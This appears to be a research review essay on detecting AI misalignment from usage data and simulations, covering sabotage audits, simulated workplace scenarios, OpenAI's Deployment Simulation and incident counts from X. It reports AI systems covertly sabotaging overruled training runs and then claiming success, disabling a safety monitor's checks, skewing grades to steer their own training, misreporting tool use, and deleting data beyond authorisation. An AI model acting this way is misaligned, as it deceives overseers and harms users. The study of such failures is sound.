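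METR's review of the August assessment was smaller than its earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, whereas in March Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Reviewers who see only the report can test whether its argument is coherent, but they have to take most of the evidence on trust. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, but a right of veto means that the public sees only the reviews that the company allows.

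### Whether the eight pathways are the right ones

Ruling out eight pathways is reassuring only if a real catastrophe would probably follow one of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends this assumption in a claim headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The defence is essentially that staff have thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that these are the most plausible pathways they could find.

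Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects the claim. He argues that success against eight known dangers is good evidence about unknown ones only if the designers of the safeguards had not prepared for those eight. He also thinks many of the pathways require almost cartoonish villainy. He contrasts them with the mostly incidental harm at OpenAI, which by his account included damage to the training pipeline.

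In its 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that a low risk on every listed pathway indicated a low risk overall, but it wrote both before the summer's incidents. A defender of the list could fairly answer that it covers routes to catastrophe, and that the attack on Hugging Face, though serious, was not a catastrophe. But that does not show that equally reckless behaviour by a more capable model would also fall short of catastrophe.

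The list helps determine what Anthropic's monitors look for. They check for behaviour that contributes to any of the eight pathways, along with broader signs such as deceiving the user. Mowshowitz would also flag anything a monitor cannot explain. Reviewing these cases would take staff time, and many would be innocent, but nobody would need to have predicted the danger.

### An audit of models trained to sabotage

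Anthropic's risk reports rely partly on audits the company runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether such an audit would catch a model that was sabotaging the company with no special effort to hide it.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about Anthropic's internal work. They instructed it to sabotage that work, recorded what it did, and removed the instructions and its private reasoning from the records. New copies trained on the edited records learned to sabotage work without being instructed to. Two of the three sabotage models were trained on examples of subtle sabotage, and the third on egregious examples. One of the two subtle models was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety rules. The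 researchers included two benign models for comparison.

Most of the sabotage was specific to Anthropic. On most tests with unrelated work, subtle flaws were no more common in the saboteurs' answers than in the benign models' answers. However, the saboteurs did somewhat worse than the benign models on work for Claude Code users, which closely resembled the training examples. A developer that studied only its customers' conversations could have missed most of what the saboteurs had learned to do. The benign models also produced flaws that looked like subtle sabotage, so a flaw by itself was weak evidence. The researchers learned more by comparing each model's work for Anthropic with its other work.

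In the audit, an automated agent called Petri placed all five models in invented situations and generated about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. It scored each transcript for various kinds of misconduct and wrote a summary of each model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. On its own, the automated agent would have caught only the egregious saboteur. Its summaries and average scores for the two subtle saboteurs did not stand out from those for the benign models.

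The automated agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of them. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2. The average is then less than 2.1, and a slightly erratic but harmless model could easily have the same average. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those the agent had marked as bizarre. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had disabled the monitor's checks for misaligned behaviour and reported that the monitor was fixed.

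Usage analysis with tools such as Clio can lose rare cases in the same way. But the experiment was unusually hard for the automated agent because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

In other respects the test was easy. Bowman knew that he was looking for saboteurs, whereas a real auditor would start out thinking sabotage unlikely. The saboteurs were sometimes blatant, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues recommend further tests with models that do only slightly worse work, that have learned to hide their aims, or that behave well when they suspect a test. The agent in the lying experiment would have been a much harder case than any of the five.

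### Simulated agents that changed the work

The models that sabotaged work in the audit had been trained to do so. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct in models that nobody had trained to misbehave. They wrote fictional workplace scenarios, used Petri to simulate them with models from six companies, and read the transcripts. They searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted the details until some did, so their counts describe those situations and don't measure how often models sabotage real work.

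In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection during training. Gemini objected twice, but the project lead overruled it and restricted what it could post. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would be noticed, so it instead replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, and the training ran without removing anything. It then reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

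Before that question, the team had no reason to suspect a problem, because the job had finished, the logs showed no errors and the summary reported success, much as in the lying experiment. If the model had refused, the work would have been delayed, but the team would not have been misled.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model classified the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 runs and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in their combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

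With only 20 runs per model, these figures are imprecise even for this one scenario. Eleven cases in 20 runs are compatible with an underlying rate of about 34% to 74%, and by the rule of three, no cases in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 15%. The researchers developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and different models might have sabotaged the work in a different scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These are too few runs to show whether sabotage was more or less likely when the model wrote that it might be in a test.

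In other simulations, agents helped a user conceal fraud, which is partly misuse, or coached people to disclose confidential information. In the simulation closest to usage analysis, models graded other models' transcripts. Lynch and colleagues selected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They asked each grader whether the model had followed its instructions, to which the correct answer was no.

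When told that transcripts with that answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When told the same about the opposite answer, it was wrong 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the graders were evidently choosing some answers for their effect on training. Some did so even when they could have declined to answer.

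The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend, and models from other companies made far fewer such errors on the same transcripts. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, although the model then declined to give a usable answer in most cases. With the original definition and no stated consequence, it was still wrong 27.8% of the time. In the errors of this kind that the researchers read, the graders did not mention the effect on training and usually reinterpreted the question, for example by counting an ethical refusal as obedience to some higher instruction.

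## Examining conversations for what the model did

Covert sabotage may leave nothing suspicious in a transcript, but most misconduct is cruder. A critic could therefore object that usage records do reveal most misconduct, even though labels of user intent do not, because a model that labels what each user wanted can also label what the assistant did wrong.

The strongest objection to the claim that usage records cannot show harm that begins with the model is that researchers can examine conversations for what the model did. This objection is largely correct. OpenAI published two methods for doing so in 2026, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried another that uses only material people have posted online. All three found real misconduct. They are worse at measuring how common it is, because none starts from a random sample of everything models do.

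### Unhappy users as a clue

To search for a known fault, a developer needs a description of it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) explains how OpenAI looks for faults that nobody has described yet. The idea is that people react when a model lets them down, even if they don't quite realise what went wrong, so conversations in which the user's mood gets worse are worth examining.

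A reasoning model acting as a judge reads past ChatGPT conversations and picks out those in which the user's mood worsens. It then considers whether anything ChatGPT did might have caused this, and writes a diagnosis supported by quotations. It does not need a list of faults to look for. Finally, models group the diagnoses to show which faults recur.

In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request didn't make clear whether to clear particular cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user then said that all their data was gone. A judge who read only the request and the code might have missed the problem, because the evidence that ChatGPT had guessed wrong came in the user's next message.

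Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. It gave delivery times, contradicted itself about its progress, and eventually admitted that it could not do the work. The judge inferred from the contradictions that the earlier promises were false. In a third case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking for the same permission instead of taking the obvious next step, though asking once would have been harmless.

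Sheahan calls all of these misalignments, using the word more broadly than Anthropic does, since the macro may have been an honest mistake.

Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Searching only those conversations would find violations more efficiently but could still miss most of them. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2% of these and 1% of the rest contain a violation. The 10,000 conversations would contain 200 violations and the other 90,000 would contain 900. The 10% share is hypothetical, but most violations would be in the other conversations unless the user's mood worsened in more than a third of all conversations.

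The selection favours faults that make people unhappy. Users did not seem to have noticed some of the faults, but the judge found them only because the conversation had gone badly for some reason. It would miss flattery that a user enjoyed, and Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to rate distorting conversations highly. OpenAI also used only conversations from people whose settings let it use their data to improve its models. The method can therefore show that a fault exists and how it arises, but the number of cases it finds would not show how common the fault is overall.

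To test the method, Sheahan had several models judge a mix of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older o3, and o3 was better than o1, at finding real faults without false alarms and at rating their severity. The method also reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 having a cooler tone and making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. This is reassuring, though rediscovering known differences is easier to verify than finding unknown ones.

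### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

By the time users complain, the model is already in their hands. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to find faults earlier. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the original reply.
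2. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every known kind of misconduct. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

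Conventional safety tests mostly use prompts written or selected to be difficult. These tests can show what a model does under pressure, but not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Models can also often tell that they are in a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests.

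The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders tracked 20 categories of misconduct. Eleven concern harmful content: harassment, hate, extremism, graphic violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, help with violent wrongdoing, help with non-violent wrongdoing, unsafe responses about self-harm, reinforcement of delusions, and encouragement of emotional reliance.

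The other nine mostly concern honesty, and few require a user with a harmful aim. The table shows their rates per 100,000 replies, including the researchers' forecasts for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2.

| What the model does | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
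| Claims to have completed a task when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents the results of its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
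| Uses a web tool as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| States in its reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The rate of false statements about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The simulation also predicted that the rate of statements the model had reason to think untrue would fall by half, but that rate rose.

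### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Whether this is good enough depends on how well a developer could have predicted the rate without the simulation.

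Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One relied on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the harmful-content categories. Across three releases, 13 of the rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) and the tests in seven (54%). Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test, so the tests predicted no change. The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16.

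The other method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this method in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine.

OpenAI emphasises the categories that changed, since these matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows in advance which categories will change. If the simulation forecasts a large increase, the developer has to decide whether the model has become worse or the simulation is wrong.

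The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation compare less favorably with those methods. Its final advantage over the Challenging Prompts tests was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers advise against treating that result as confirmatory.

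### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues describe a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for information. The user may get the right number but a false impression of how the model obtained it. This form of reward hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and no user had to ask for it.

This fault was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, the automated auditor detected it, so OpenAI could have discovered the fault before release even though the older conversations did not contain it. But detecting one relatively common fault that the researchers already knew about is limited evidence that the auditor would detect others.

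The simulation later underestimated the same fault in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations a second time. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation itself. They found that it caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

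The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT produced no calculator hacking. Given the earlier miss, the rate in real use would be more convincing. The card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, so that release went without the fifth step's comparison, which makes the forecasts accountable.

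### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent's next step depends on the files it opens and the errors it encounters, and many of these will have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would also be dangerous, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the result of each tool command. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past commands and results, as well as read-only access to network services.

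A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it was made with them, almost exactly the rate expected from random guessing.

Fooling a judge is impressive, but it does not guarantee that the agent misbehaves as often as it would in reality. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code, and these may have been simpler than the rest. Unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator whose tools worked too smoothly could make an agent look safer than it is. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time.

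The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was still useful. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same internal coding sessions, and the newer model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of employees' real sessions showed a similar increase, though such actions remained rare. In one session, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files.

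OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the three methods, Deployment Simulation comes closest to measuring a rate, but only for the conversations it samples. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Enterprise customers and API users. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive subjects. The sampled conversations are also with an older model, and users may ask a more capable one for different things.

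The simulation usually generates only one reply, so it cannot show how a model and a user influence each other over many turns. Early experiments with longer simulations, however, did not improve the forecasts. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Many of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss deception that does not appear in it.

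### A check with public conversations

Outsiders cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 if they agreed to have their anonymised conversations released. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

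*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but not to detect that a fault has become twice as common.

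GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in real use. Conversations recorded more than a year before the model existed could thus expose a fault specific to it. This supports the critic's objection, since an outsider could have found the fault without OpenAI's private records.

WildChat is much less useful for studying agents. Forecasting errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work than for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Outside researchers also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

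WildChat's users chose to let others read their conversations, so the dataset probably excludes many of the most private ones. OpenAI could measure how much this mattered because it had private data to compare it with. Nobody has published the same check for other companies' models.

Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from the auditing tool Petri, and GPT-5.4's judgments ranked them in almost the same order as those scores did. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

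### Incidents that people post on X

Users sometimes post screenshots on X when an agent does something alarming. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. For example, the count can include an agent that openly ignores an order to stop.

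The study searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. The study calls these transcripts, although many were probably just posts with a picture.

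Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which misalignment or covert behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The researchers instructed the model to exclude jokes, deliberate attempts to provoke the AI, and refusals that worked as intended. 895 posts scored at least 5. The researchers then removed experiments and merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One of these, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

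Most of the evidence was moderate. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

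The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with the experts' consensus, while the experts reached 0.70 with each other. But the researchers chose Opus 4.6 because it did best of nine models on those same posts, so 0.77 is probably slightly too high. The test is also too small to rule out a low rate of false alarms. If the model had wrongly given a score of 5 to one in a thousand of the 183,420 posts, those errors would account for about 180 of the 895.

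Even so, the study provides good evidence that some of these behaviours happen outside laboratories. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, contained only a small fraction of the incidents. It is less certain that the incidents amount to scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain several of the most harmful ones, including the deletion of databases.

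### Why a fivefold rise may not mean worse models

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. It would be natural to conclude that models were becoming more likely to misbehave, but the number of posts depends on three things:

posts = number of uses × misconduct per use × share of cases that users post

The table shows some invented figures for the first month and four ways in which the number of posts could become five times larger.

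| | Agent tasks | Misconduct per task | Share of cases posted | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| People use agents more | 5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 300 |
| People use agents more and post more readily | 2.5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 300 |
| Use grows tenfold and agents become safer | 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | 6% | 300 |
| Agents become worse | 1 million | 1 in 200 | 6% | 300 |

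The rate of misconduct per task stays the same in the second and third rows and halves in the fourth. Someone who could see only the posts could not tell these cases from the one in the last row, where agents have become five times more likely to misbehave.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for some of this. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by only 1.7 times, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI by 1.3 times, so more talk about AI misbehaviour cannot easily explain the whole increase. But the number of posts is a poor measure of how much people use agents. OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several companies released more capable coding models over the following months. A screenshot of an agent wiping a hard drive is also more convincing than one of a chatbot being evasive. The researchers accept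 that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

The people who post are also not typical of everyone who uses agents. Users of X include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, while employees who see an agent misbehave at work may not be free to share the evidence. Other users will not recognise what has happened. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, but researchers cannot tell from the posts how much higher. To calculate a rate, they would need to know how many tasks agents performed each month and what share of users reported a problem. Developers could supply the first figure from their own records, and a survey of users could estimate the second.

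## Dependence that builds up over many conversations

If an agent wipes someone's hard drive, the owner can post a screenshot, but a person who has gradually stopped making decisions without a chatbot may have nothing to show, because each conversation went well. Any harm would lie in how the person changed over hundreds of conversations.

### What counts as dependence

Dependence is reliance on AI that leaves a person less able or less willing to act or judge without it. Heavy use alone does not establish dependence, since a translator who consults a chatbot fifty times a day might work almost as well when the service is down. Even someone who uses a chatbot once a week may be dependent on it, such as a manager who no longer trusts herself to write the staff appraisals she used to write alone.

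Handing over a task is usually sensible if the person gains more than they give up and can still tell when the result is bad. For example, someone who lets an agent book flights can still notice a nine-hour layover and book a different flight.

A person can also lose a skill without becoming worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. People can also become dependent without losing any skill. For example, a man might still write good emails but no longer send one until a chatbot has approved it.

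Emotional attachment is also distinct from dependence. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, someone with mild attachment enjoys a pleasant routine with the AI, but their sense of self-worth remains independent of it. They might miss the chatbot but manage well without it, while someone who feels no affection for it might be unable to plan a week without it.

### From conversations to people

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a month, and in 10% of those conversations the user hands over a decision they would once have made alone. Every user might do this once, or 100 users might do it every time and the other 900 never. The two cases would look the same to anyone who examined the conversations one at a time.

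An analyst who could link just two conversations like this to the same account would learn a lot more. If every user hands over one decision a month, nobody has two of these conversations that month. If a tenth of users always hand over their decisions, 100 people have ten each. The first pattern looks like ordinary delegation, but the second might be dependence. To know, the analyst would still have to find out whether those 100 people could decide for themselves.

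Dependence also develops over time, and monthly totals can hide this. If 10% of 1,000 users handed over every decision to an AI each month, the monthly total would be identical whether they were the same 100 people all year or a different 100 each month who then stopped.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.ai, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to look for such problems in usage records. The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

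Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by pressuring them to rank economic needs above nature when they otherwise wouldn't. Or it might distort their actions, if they see the forest accurately and care about it but are too busy to write to the planners themselves, and so send an AI-drafted comment that misstates their position.

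After an initial screening, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of distortion, from "none" to "severe". It also rated four circumstances that the researchers expected to make distortion more likely. The table combines the definitions in the paper with the rates in Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the model rated | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
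|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or has severely impaired judgment | 1 in 300 |
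| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to it completely | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion.

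The row on reliance comes closest to dependence, but the same rate per conversation can correspond to very different shares of users. If severely reliant users have ten times as many conversations as everyone else and show their reliance in all of them, a rate of 1 in 2,500 conversations corresponds to about 1 in 25,000 users. If they instead talk to Claude as often as everyone else but show their reliance in just one conversation in twenty, the same rate corresponds to 1 in 125 users.

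Users mostly invited the distortion by asking who was right in a quarrel or what to text a partner, and they usually accepted the answer. In conversations about beliefs, the distortion usually came from flattery. The user proposed a theory, the assistant confirmed it, and the user built a bigger theory on it. Most of these conversations escalated. Conversations about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level throughout, with users returning for a verdict or a script at each new decision. A growing habit of relying on the assistant for decisions might be visible only across conversations, which the researchers could not compare.

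### How far to trust the ratings

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also removed slightly more than a tenth of the validation-set conversations rated moderate or severe, so the published rates may be a little low. The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise.

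The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment, rather than actual disempowerment, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest, and an observer who heard only the consultation might not be able to tell.

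Because privacy restrictions confined the study to single transcripts, the researchers defined empowerment within one situation, which a single transcript could show. Their definition therefore didn't cover whether a person was losing, over months, the capacity to decide.

### The rise over time, and the thumbs up

The rise in potential for distortion described earlier was measured across more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary chats. The share with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10% throughout.

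People talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so a change of topic cannot fully explain the increase. The increase was too gradual to be due only to the release of new models. Signs of vulnerability also increased, perhaps because users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

The trend could also be partly an illusion created by who gives feedback. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have potential for distortion, and a better model then eliminates 300 complaints about basic errors. The share rises from 2% to nearly 3%, although the number of conversations with that potential hasn't changed.

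Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with potential for distortion more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgments against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations more highly than average. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but the ratings are misleading when users don't recognise the harm.

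This matters because developers use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies by how well they match such preferences. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting replies by score did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This suggests that, at least on these prompts, ordinary preference training would neither have made the problem much worse nor have fixed it.

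The study shows that usage analysis can find a kind of harm that involves no malicious user, identify the topics where it is concentrated, and describe how it happens, without anyone reading private chats. But the study could not follow individual users from one week to the next. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

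### Following people instead of transcripts

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether chatbots make them dependent. Repeated surveys can show whether the same people delegate heavily to AI in February and March, and whether their confidence fell before or after they began to rely on it. Researchers can randomly assign AI use to find out whether it caused the change, and test people without AI to measure what they can do on their own.

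One large trial on emotional dependence used the first two methods. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

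After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused these changes. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable than people who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned a length of time, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, a person whose friends had just moved away might have talked to ChatGPT for longer because they were becoming lonely.

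The comparison between voice and text is better but has a subtler flaw. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But the voices themselves made people talk for longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day was therefore ordinary with the engaging voice, but people who typed for that long were unusually keen users. By holding time constant, the researchers compared somewhat different kinds of people and lost part of the benefit of random assignment.

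At average levels of use, participants assigned to personal topics became less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation, such as asking for advice or explanations, was associated with greater dependence. An analyst who searched for dependence only in conversations about feelings could miss these users.

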